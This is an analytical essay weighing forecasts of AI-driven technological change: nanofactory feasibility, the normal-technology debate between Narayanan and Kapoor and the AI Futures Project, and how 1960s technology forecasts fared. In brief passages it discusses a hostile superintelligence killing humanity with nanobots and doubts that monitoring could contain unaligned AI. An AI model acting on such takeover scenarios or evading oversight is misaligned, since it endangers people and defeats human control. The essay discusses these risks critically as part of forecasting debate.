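The same invention often runs into several of these constraints, so removing one still leaves the others. Moulton Taylor won American certification in 1956 for his Aerocar, a car with detachable wings, yet he built only about six. A flying car has to be light enough to fly and sturdy enough for the road, so it tends to be mediocre as both an aircraft and a car. It also costs more than an ordinary car, and its driver needs a pilot's licence.

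The obstacle to a technology can change over time, as it did with the nuclear engine. President Kennedy postponed the test flight because of a flaw that engineers had not yet found, and President Johnson cancelled the flight a few months later to save money. A forecaster in 1962 could have been right to doubt the project, but for a reason that soon stopped mattering.

Intelligence is most directly useful for fixing engineering flaws, and it can often lower costs. It can sometimes reveal a way around a physical limit, such as sending a message instead of travelling. Whether AI could also create demand, build supply chains quickly or change the law depends on much more than its intelligence.

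### titotal's investigation of nanotechnology

titotal had looked closely at one of the technologies on Dickens's list two and a half years before their exchange. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) examines a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, in which a hostile AI kills everyone with microscopic machines made of diamond-like material. titotal is a physicist who simulates matter at this scale, but claims no special expertise in building such machines.

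The Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s, made the most direct attempt to build them. Its main figures were Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. Its *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a factory that might fit on a desk, take in simple molecules such as propane, and make large diamond-like products with every atom in its place. The researchers planned to finish three of their four stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

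Their first task was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool cannot grip atoms by friction, so it must form a chemical bond with them and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the foundation and then ripping your hand away.

The researchers simulated a tool tip that held the carbon with two atoms of germanium. Lowering the carbon onto the diamond was easy, because the new bonds released energy. Pulling the tip away took about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply. But nothing made the carbon stay behind, and coming away with the tip took less energy. The germanium tip failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper from the project reported that the germanium tip worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe but could not rule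 out. The simulations also showed that two tips would fuse if they met, and that a tip could pick up hydrogen from its neighbour and become useless.

Only one team tried any of this in a laboratory. Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham began in 2008, and after ten months of work on diamond his group had a few blurry images of the surface. The problem was the microscope, which works by moving a very fine tip over the atoms. On silicon, researchers can restore a damaged tip with a pulse of voltage or by pushing it into the surface. On diamond, they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. Without clear images, the team could not have checked whether an atom was in the right place. It switched to silicon and succeeded in operating a tiny mechanical switch.

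titotal thinks that a theorist could easily miss a problem like this, and that someone outside the field could hardly predict it. This supports the constraints view better than the Mars plans do, because the obstacle lay in the work itself and nobody could have read about it in a budget. But even here, one person had an inkling. Moriarty had written a sceptical critique in 2004, in which he warned that a good tip takes a lot of time and patience and that molecules often stick to it. As with Mars, the relevant knowledge existed, but not among the people making the optimistic forecasts.

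titotal did not conclude that nanotechnology is hopeless. Chemists in Britain have made a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule and puts it down elsewhere, and other researchers fold DNA into boxes and simple robots. But titotal guessed that Drexler's kind of factory would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it ever came. Earlier guesses had been much too hopeful. In 1995 Drexler was suggesting about 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky expected it no later than 2010.

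Kokotajlo replied that the current rate was irrelevant and asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He put the chance that a diamond-like nanofactory is physically possible at about 80%, or 95% if any material could be used. His "wild" guess was about a 50% chance that some extremely powerful nanofactory would actually appear, but only about 5% for a diamond-like one.

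titotal agreed with more of this than one might expect, giving over 95% to the claim that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible. For diamond-like factories, however, titotal's figure was only 0–10%, because a single unworkable step would ruin the whole process. titotal still doubted that a million superintelligences would manage it in a few years. If they relied on human laboratory staff, the experiments would go at a human pace. If they wanted to do without the staff, they would first have to build an automated laboratory, which would itself need people and probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought that people under the direction of superintelligences need not work at their usual pace, and that the laboratory might take less than a year or a couple of years, and no more than a few.

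Neither had evidence about how many experiments the job would take, and both admitted they were guessing. titotal also assumed the AI would have to work in secret, which rules out large laboratories and open recruitment. Dickens does not assume this. If governments and companies helped, some of titotal's difficulties would shrink, but the tips would still stick to each other.

### Inventions that nobody has described

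The constraints so far have concerned technologies that people had imagined, but the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke also considered those they had not. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), he distinguished two ways in which forecasters go wrong. In a *failure of nerve*, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept where they lead. For example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that nobody could build a practical flying machine, shortly before the Wright brothers flew. In a *failure of imagination*, the forecaster does not allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that we could never learn what the stars are made of, but within about 25 years scientists were working it out from the stars' light.

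Dickens could fairly suspect some of his opponents of a failure of nerve. But both of Clarke's failures lead people to expect too little, and the Mars planners made the opposite mistake. So did Clarke, whose timetable had people landing on other planets by about 1980.

Clarke's lists of inventions are more useful to titotal. One list has things that people had expected long before they were possible, such as flying machines, submarines, spaceships and robots. The other has things that had surprised people, including X-rays, radio, photography, sound recording and nuclear energy. The expected list also includes immortality, invisibility and teleportation, so people evidently could learn very little from centuries of expectation about which of these they would get. Digital minds and self-replicating probes clearly belong on the expected list, and that alone is no reason to think they are coming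 soon.

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that part of the future is unpredictable in principle. His premise was that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history. But nobody can predict by scientific methods what future science will discover, he reasoned, because anyone who could work out tomorrow's knowledge today would already have it. He concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. Popper thought this held for calculating machines too, since no predictor can work out its own future results in advance.

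Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with a conversation set in the Old Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. Nobody can predict an invention of this kind without describing it, which amounts to inventing it.

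The example works only for inventions that consist mainly of a new idea. Nobody could have predicted the concept of a wheel, but once it existed, it was possible to predict that a village would own a hundred wheels by the next harvest. Every named item on Dickens's list has already been conceived, so MacIntyre's argument still allows us to predict them, though not to list every future technology. If a step towards nanotechnology requires an idea nobody has had yet, nobody can describe that step, and any estimate of how long it will take rests on a guess.

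People can also predict that inventions will come without knowing what they will be. Patent offices hire examiners for applications that nobody has written yet. Moore predicted the number of components on a chip without knowing every method that engineers would use to fit them on. Dickens points out that if you could predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, you could beat him, yet you can be fairly sure that he will beat an amateur. On this reasoning, people could know that a superintelligence would transform technology without knowing how.

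That supports Dickens's claim that the future will be unrecognisable. It gives less support to a prediction that a particular machine will be built, because a chess player has one agreed goal and a superintelligence might have many. Someone who knows only that Carlsen will win doesn't know whether he will promote a pawn. Similarly, an AI that could build self-replicating probes might find a better way to achieve the same purpose.

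### The reply that this was progress at human speed

Dickens's side can answer most of these examples with one argument. From 1965 to 2026, human researchers worked at human speed, and at Kokotajlo's hundredfold rate the same work would take just over seven months. The absence of Mars landings, flying cars and nanofactories after the equivalent of seven months is weak evidence about what will arrive in five years.

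This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the technologies will never come. It also makes errors about their order matter less. If humanity would develop nearly everything on the list within 500 years, and AI compresses those 500 years of progress into five, then a forecast about nanotechnology that would have been wrong by a century is wrong by only one year. The unpredictability that titotal describes would still be real, but it would last only about five years.

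However, the answer assumes that whatever caused the delays would also speed up 100 times. Moriarty's group might have learned to image diamond much sooner if it had thought 100 times faster, but it would still have had to carry the tip to the metal and back. NASA's engineers already had a plan for Mars, but the programme stopped because Congress refused to pay for it. Faster thinking would not necessarily have changed that decision.

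A much richer society might not refuse. At its peak, von Braun's programme would have taken about 0.6% of American national income. If AI made the economy 100 times larger, the same programme would take about 0.006%, and a small group of enthusiasts could then go to Mars without persuading the other 53%. But society would first have to build the mines, factories and power stations that an economy of that size needs.

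## The case that institutions and adoption set the pace

A technology can work well and be affordable, yet still take decades to change very much. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. For nearly 40 years afterwards, electricity made little difference to productivity, even in factories that installed it. The gains came once owners redesigned their factories around the production line, which also meant hiring, training and managing people differently.

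The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this history from the economist Paul David and expect something similar from AI. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which gave the normal-technology view its name. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. But they expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, even if AI itself improves very quickly.

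### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people often call "AI progress". *Invention* produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *Innovation* turns methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of use, which sometimes happens only after firms, habits and laws have changed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan gives the example of a language model that leads to a code editor, and early users of such tools who make simple apps with AI.

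Each stage has its own limits. Invention can slow down when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as AI researchers did during the decades when they neglected neural networks. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. The limit on invention is the weakest, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument would hold even if invention became arbitrarily fast.

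Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the task well. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have to practise on roads that people are using, so developers could expand the trials only gradually, and the process took over two decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes this dependence on lessons from real use as the hallmark of a normal technology. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm.

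Adoption depends on habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Some researchers had pointed out that generative AI reached 40% within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, while chatbots are cheap or free, so the comparison is weak evidence of how deeply people have adopted either.

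Diffusion is slowest where safety matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complex models can fail in ways that their testers do not notice. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

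These delays also matter for jobs. Dickens expects almost universal unemployment, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that when machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. They expect a growing share of that work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. People did move to other work when machines took over physical labour, but this requires that some useful work always remains for people, which Dickens denies.

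### A forecast about speed

titotal's doubts start earlier in the life of a technology. titotal asks whether an invention will work and whether anyone will find it worth having. Narayanan and Kapoor can grant that it works, and ask how long people take to reorganise their lives around it. They also commit themselves to an answer. When members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, asked what the world would look like in 2027, they replied that it would look pretty much like 2025. A supporter of the constraints view has no need to say anything so definite.

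They are much less definite about what form the change will take. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025 on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they write that the social effects of AI three to five years later are "anyone's guess", even if AI gains no new abilities. Their example is Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 looks like*. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but he got the general direction of its social effects wrong, as he later conceded. This is a slightly awkward case for titotal, because the technology was easier to foresee than what people did with it. But Kokotajlo was looking only five years ahead, at a technology that already existed in an early form.

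Their forecast also stops at a world with AI far more advanced than today's. They are as agnostic as titotal about what comes after that. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have predicted computers.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

Scott Alexander and his colleagues answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and the resulting systems to be capable enough to make most of Narayanan and Kapoor's limits irrelevant. They dispute six claims, three of which concern the pace of change.

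They first address the claim that AI will spread slowly. They argue that although hospitals and courts are cautious, the most aggressive users set the pace. People can consult a chatbot much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, without waiting for their employer to install anything. Alexander, who is a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He also mentions Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people continued asking it questions after it returned.

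The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on AI companies, the government and the military, and not at all on hospitals. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so they could apply each new model to their research at once. Alexander and his colleagues accept that industry has more barriers, especially where it needs robots and rebuilt factories, but they expect AI to help overcome those too.

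They then address the limits on learning by comparing self-driving cars, which needed two decades, with a teenager, who learns to drive in a few months. They conclude that the delay came from how inefficiently AI learned from experience, and they see no reason why future AI should not learn at least as efficiently as a human. This is a good reply to the car example, but it is weaker against a drug trial, where even a perfect learner has to wait to see what happens to the patients.

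The third dispute is about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept is incoherent, because what matters is power over the world, which people gain by using tools, including AI. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. Alexander and his colleagues agree that chance sets a limit, but see no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. They point out that exceptional people have repeatedly surpassed the previous best, and think it would be strange if the present record happened to be the highest possible.

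The other three claims are about safety. Alexander and his colleagues doubt that monitoring and auditing could contain AI much more capable than humans unless the AI is also *aligned*, meaning that its goals fit human interests. They reject setting aside some risks as "speculative", and compare this to the early weeks of 2020, when some people dismissed the risk of a global pandemic because it had not happened yet. They also argue that people should prepare now even for a danger 50 years away. Someone could accept all three claims and still expect AI to change society slowly.

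### What Narayanan and Kapoor answered

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point because they thought Alexander had mostly talked past them, but they did answer him on self-improvement. They wrote that an AI that redesigned itself would still face external obstacles that no improvement in its design would remove. So they do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

This answer is convincing about some obstacles but less so about others. Improving an AI's design does not by itself make a crop ripen sooner. But a better-designed AI might write a better application to a regulator, or persuade an official to approve it, and the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to overcome bureaucratic delays in roughly this way. Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept that such an AI could exist, so the two sides do not compare how it would deal with a bureaucracy.

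They also objected to the figures on adoption. "Deployment is not diffusion," they wrote, meaning that a company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a feature in a day without many of them using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. GPT-5 then began choosing such models automatically, and use rose sharply. They also cited an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

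That is far from Alexander's 76%. The two figures can both be right, since "clinical decisions" can cover much more than second opinions, but they give very different impressions of how much medicine has changed. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has adopted AI, even if the hospital, its insurers and malpractice law haven't changed.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In 2025 he and Kapoor had written that their framework would hold even if AI improved itself, though they acknowledged in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. The keynote made that exception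 part of the main argument. This brings Narayanan's position closer to that of the AI Futures Project, which thinks the exception is likely to occur within years.

### The charge of inconsistency

Dickens objects to people who seem to trust AGI to solve the technical problems of cultivated meat but expect the same regulatory hurdles afterwards. McKay had explained that she kept existing institutions fixed to allow an analysis that people could act on. Dickens answers in a footnote that someone who is extremely uncertain may decline to predict, but that predicting no change "is still a prediction".

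Dickens suggests that analysts who only want something manageable to analyse could instead assume that the first superintelligence takes its values from a written constitution and becomes the government of the world. They could then ignore lobbyists and regulators and study the constitution. He thinks this scenario is unlikely, but more likely than institutions staying as they are.

McKay can fairly say that she was making an assumption, not a forecast. But an organisation should ask how likely that assumption is before basing a long-term plan on her analysis.

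Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with Dickens. They warn that people who look for a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". But fast invention followed by slow regulation is consistent, and their four stages would lead us to expect it. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernise it have become obvious. The inconsistency arises only when someone says that AGI can do all cognitive work but applies this to laboratory research and not to lobbying.

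Even AGI that was brilliant at lobbying might not change the law quickly. If anyone could use it, opponents of a reform could use it too. Narayanan and Kapoor describe something similar in legal services, where both sides in a dispute can use AI to do more work and the public gains little. Dickens gives good reasons to think that AGI would change the politics of regulation, but we can't infer from them which rules would survive.

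Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, make nearly the opposite complaint. They say that writers on AGI treat it as an *alkahest*, the alchemists' universal solvent, which would dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. This partly describes Dickens, who expects institutions to dissolve but expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone rather than bring progress.

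### AI that stays uneven

Hodz's comment best resolves the inconsistency. If AI is very good at some work and poor at other work, a person can expect it to transform the first kind and leave much of the second unchanged. On this view, AI could help invent a product but be unable to run the campaign to legalise it.

Hodz gave several reasons why the unevenness might last. Robots might not improve fast enough to take over laboratory work, and medicine and personal care might always need a human touch. Hodz also pointed to an Anthropic chart that showed a wide gap between the work AI could do in theory and the work people were observed using it for, and added that using AI for a task does not mean replacing the worker. Finally, Hodz suggested that *Moravec's paradox* might hold for another couple of decades. This is the observation that tasks easy for people, such as handling objects, are often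 hard for machines, and the reverse. Even people who expect slow change disagree about this last reason. In *At a glance*, an index of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor call the paradox "neither true nor useful".

Hodz called this future very possible, "though perhaps not very probable". Dickens replied that AI skilled at programming and mathematics would soon help build a successor without the gaps.

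This assumes that AI research is mostly programming and mathematics. A researcher also has to choose what to try and judge whether the result means anything. In an August 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, but they base this on only two case studies and call the evidence early.

Claims about fully automated programming also need some care. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Writing with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) found that the prompt ran to thousands of lines. Google had not released the code, so nobody outside the company could check how much of it the agents had copied. The five writers still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting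 stuck.

Even if AI research sped up, the gaps would not all close at the same rate. A new model can practise programming on a computer and find out within seconds whether its code runs, but it would take longer to learn whether a patient trusts it or a source will talk to it. Dickens makes a good argument that unevenness among computer-based tasks would be short-lived, but it is weaker for work that AI can learn only by doing it with people.

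### What adoption figures can show

The economy of early 2026 looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected. In May, they reported that the journalist Derek Thompson had found average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. Thompson thought this was consistent with AI being a normal technology. But averages for a whole economy can hide large changes in a few firms, and these figures would look much the same whether a sudden change was about to happen or a slow one had just begun.

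Surveys of users give a different impression. In 2025 the AI Futures Project cited one in which 62% of programmers said they used AI to help them code, and another in which 51% of government employees said they used it daily or several times a week. Such surveys show how many people use AI but not how much their work depends on it, since an official who has a chatbot tidy up emails counts the same as one whose whole job has changed.

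The surveys also don't show that the tools help. In a footnote, Alexander and his colleagues mention one study's claim that AI made programmers less productive. They think this would strengthen their case, because if people adopt an unhelpful tool this quickly, they should adopt a helpful one even faster. But it would also mean that adoption can come well before any economic benefit, as it did when factories first installed electricity.

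Both sides can accept these figures, because someone who expects AI companies to automate their own research first would not be surprised if most other firms had changed little by 2026.

More fundamentally, the data cannot test a world with AGI because firms have so far had to rely on people to find uses for AI, redesign the work and check the results. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay to how slowly people and organisations change. AGI, unlike the electric motor, could by definition do practically all of the thinking needed to redesign a workplace around it, and entrepreneurs could use it to start new firms without waiting for the old ones to adapt. They would still need permits, customers and buildings, and a survey taken in 2026 cannot measure how long those would take to get.

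## How technology forecasts from the 1960s turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast about the world after AGI, but the deadlines of many older technology forecasts have passed. In the 1960s, groups of well-informed people predicted which technologies would arrive by 1984 or 2000. Researchers have since checked how many of these predictions, and of some later ones, came true. The share they counted as correct ranges from under 10% to over 80%, and much of that difference comes from how they graded the forecasts.

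### The RAND panels

The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, worked mainly on military questions in the early 1960s. For a study that began in 1963, Gordon and Helmer asked experts what the next fifty years would bring in science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons (*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, 1964). They approached about 150 people and 82 took part, about half of them RAND staff and consultants. Gordon recalled in *The Delphi Method* (2016) that Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were among the participants.

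RAND used the Delphi method to get a group opinion without a meeting, where the loudest person might win the argument. Each of the six panels answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, and nobody knew who else was on the panel. The science panel first suggested inventions, which Gordon and Helmer turned into a list of 49. The experts then estimated the probability that each invention would arrive in each of several periods. From these answers, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave the invention a 50% chance of arriving, and took the median. In later rounds, they told the panel the majority view and why some members disagreed, then asked again.

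The forecast dates were not always firm. The median date for widespread use of drugs that change personality moved 67 years earlier in a few months, from 2050 in the second questionnaire to 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question and some members of the panel had changed, so they couldn't say how much of the shift was a real change of mind.

Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' answers into a picture of 1984. Surgeons would routinely transplant organs, satellites would carry messages around the world, and machines would translate languages. The Moon would have a permanent base, and crews would have flown past Mars and Venus. By 2000, people would have landed on Mars, nuclear fusion would supply power, and doctors would be able to immunise people against bacterial and viral diseases in general. Newspapers printed at home appeared only in the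 picture of 2100, along with household robots, but many people were already reading newspapers on their home computers by 2000.

Gordon later made a quick list of 13 forecasts that he thought were accurate, including desalination of sea water, oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automatic translation. He also listed five big misses: fusion power, general immunisation, weather control, a Mars landing and a world population below 6 billion in 2000.

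Gordon's list of successes is generous. The panel had predicted "reliable" weather forecasts, and he gave it credit for "more reliable" ones. It had also predicted synthetic protein that companies could profitably sell as food, but he listed only "synthetic proteins". The contraceptive pill was already on sale in the United States in 1964, so forecasting it took little foresight. Automatic translation arrived, but decades after 1984.

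In a short article for RAND, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) also found many successes but noted that the population forecast was about 80 years off. The panel had expected 8 billion people by 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn was a nuclear strategist who left RAND and helped found the Hudson Institute. In 1967 he and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of the institute's work. It lists 100 innovations that they called "very likely" before the end of the century, 25 less likely ones, and ten "radical possibilities" that they did not expect by 2000, "or perhaps ever".

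Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reported how a panel of experts graded Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight people with backgrounds in science and industry each marked every forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 a good one that had come true. A 3 meant that it had not happened yet but might, a 4 that it was wrong, and a 5 that the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 of the hundred had an average mark of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

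The highest-rated forecasts were for cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and lasers. The lowest-rated were for human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and cheap missile defence. Albright divided the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computing and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any other field.

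Some forecasts failed for reasons unrelated to engineering. The economist John Kay points out that automated grocery stores are feasible but people don't want them. He also lists "relatively effective appetite and weight control" among the forecasts that had not come true. Drug companies have since produced medicines that do this quite well, so Kahn and Wiener were wrong only in expecting it by 2000.

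How bad a result 45% is depends on what Kahn and Wiener meant by "very likely". They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that there was "a great likelihood" of it arriving by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considers two readings. They may have expected 90–95 of the hundred innovations to arrive, or they may have thought that 90–95 of them each had a good chance of arriving, perhaps 65–90%. They were overconfident on both readings, but much more so on the first.

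Muehlhauser prefers the first interpretation because Kahn and Wiener called the 25 less likely innovations "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If those 25 were less likely than the hundred, each of the hundred must have had a probability above 83%. The inference is clever, but it takes a loose remark about betting odds rather literally. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future", although Muehlhauser doubts that they meant this to cover their list of innovations.

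He adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to estimate the same hundred innovations. We therefore can't tell whether they would have done better than 45%.

### Forecasts with a date and forecasts for soldiers

Albright's judges counted a forecast as correct if the innovation had arrived by 2000, even if it arrived long before. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter test. Each forecast named a year, and the technology could miss that year by at most 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a technology predicted in 1990 for 2010 had to arrive between 2004 and 2016.

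About 38–39% of forecasts for the next ten years passed this test, but only 14% of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead did, even though they had more room for error. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% doesn't directly measure forecasts like those of Kahn and Wiener.

Fye and colleagues also found that technologies arrived earlier than predicted as often as they arrived later. This is slightly surprising, since *The Year 2000* and the plans for Mars suggest that forecasters are usually too hopeful. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post based on one reader's impressions of many old predictions, takes the more familiar view that futurists are too optimistic about dates. It also says they are good at judging what will be feasible but bad at foreseeing the social effects. Fye and colleagues' finding comes from a larger and more systematic collection,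 though averaging over many kinds of technology may hide a bias in forecasts of the most ambitious ones.

The most favourable of the large scorings is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade 81 forecasts for 2020, taken from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of which was a novel. A technology counted as having arrived if anyone in any advanced country had put it on sale, used it even experimentally, or built a complete system that passed its tests, even if no army had adopted it. The scientists could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a forecast that was half true.

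The average score was 0.76. It was 0.87 for technologies that mainly collect, process or disrupt information, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Kott and Perconti calculated that a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. They also quote Albright's explanation for the similar gap in *The Year 2000*, which was that computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Moore had used the same trend two years earlier to forecast the home computer.

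Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers did better than others. Three groups using different forecasts and different rules therefore agree on this point, which makes it more trustworthy than any of their overall percentages. Digital minds are the only item on Dickens's list that mostly concerns information. Molecular machines, Dyson swarms and probes seem to belong with the physical technologies, where forecasters have done worse. But Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about robots did well too, so the distinction between information and physical technologies may not be quite the right one.

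### Famous futurists

The programmer Dan Luu graded individual futurists and was far less impressed. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who became a director of engineering at Google, is known for predicting that technology will improve faster and faster. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions had come true and another 12 were off by only a year or two, for a total of 86%. Luu checked the list Diamandis cited and found that 7% were right. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon at 10%.

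One of Luu's examples is life expectancy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life every year, and would be adding more than a year within ten years. Luu found that the actual annual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide, much of it from poorer countries catching up, and 0.2 years in the United States. Luu calls this "rounding up" and thinks it is common among people who apply one big idea to every subject. Kurzweil later postponed his date by more than the time that had passed.

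Luu found better forecasters among people who knew a field in detail, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bold predictions. Luu selected these forecasters from memory and admits this could bias the comparison.

Karnofsky has judged futurists more favourably. In 2022 he discussed a scoring he had commissioned of forecasts by Asimov, Clarke and fellow science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, and concluded that the record of futurists seemed fine. He was asking whether people should give up on long-range forecasting, and even a mixed record can be a reason to continue. Forecasters would need a much better record for readers to rely on them about whether a whole list of technologies will arrive.

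### Why the scores disagree

Kurzweil's scores of 7% and 86% show how much a forecaster's score depends on who grades it. Forecasters who grade themselves tend to score well. The futurist Andy Hines reports a score of about 67% for himself and his colleagues, and says Kurzweil has claimed that 78% of his own forecasts were "dead on" and only 3% were wrong. Kott and Perconti's judges graded other people's forecasts, but they had spent their careers developing army technology and might have been inclined to see progress in it. They may also have known more about it than anyone else, so their background doesn't necessarily make their grades less accurate.

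Graders have more freedom when forecasts are vague. Albright's judges largely agreed about satellite broadcasts to people's homes, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which could mean many things. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* concludes that past exercises teach us little, partly because many of the forecasts are too imprecise to judge. It says the scorings by Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti share many of these limitations.

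The rule about dates can also change whether a forecast counts as a success. Suppose an expert in 1964 predicted automatic translation for 1984. The prediction failed under Fye and colleagues' rule, which required good translation machines to appear between 1978 and 1990, but it succeeded under Gordon's informal test because the machines exist now. Dickens's timetable depends on the technologies passing the stricter test.

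The choice of forecasts also affects the score. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess. They also removed conditions, so that "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available", which probably made the forecasters look worse. But their list includes some forecasts that a technology would *not* arrive. One source said that neither ground vehicles nor aircraft would carry laser weapons, while two others predicted a laser on an aircraft that could shoot down other aircraft. A list with such conflicting forecasts could not score 100%. More importantly, a correct forecast of absence raises the score even though no technology has arrived. The same is true of a study of mental health care that Kott and Perconti cite, in which 18 forecasts made in 1981 scored 72%. Nine of the 18 were predictions that something would not happen.

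These percentages exclude technologies that the forecasters missed completely. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the more profound limitation of their work, and Gordon and Helmer warned in 1964 that their method could not find unexpected breakthroughs. A list could score 80% and still leave out the invention that changed the world most. titotal expects surprises of that kind, but we cannot estimate from these studies how common they are.

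### Forecasts of thinking machines

Forecasters predicted the development of computers well, but were much less accurate about what kinds of thinking computers would be able to do. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. This was roughly a forecast of AGI, with physical work included, and no machine came close to it by 1985.

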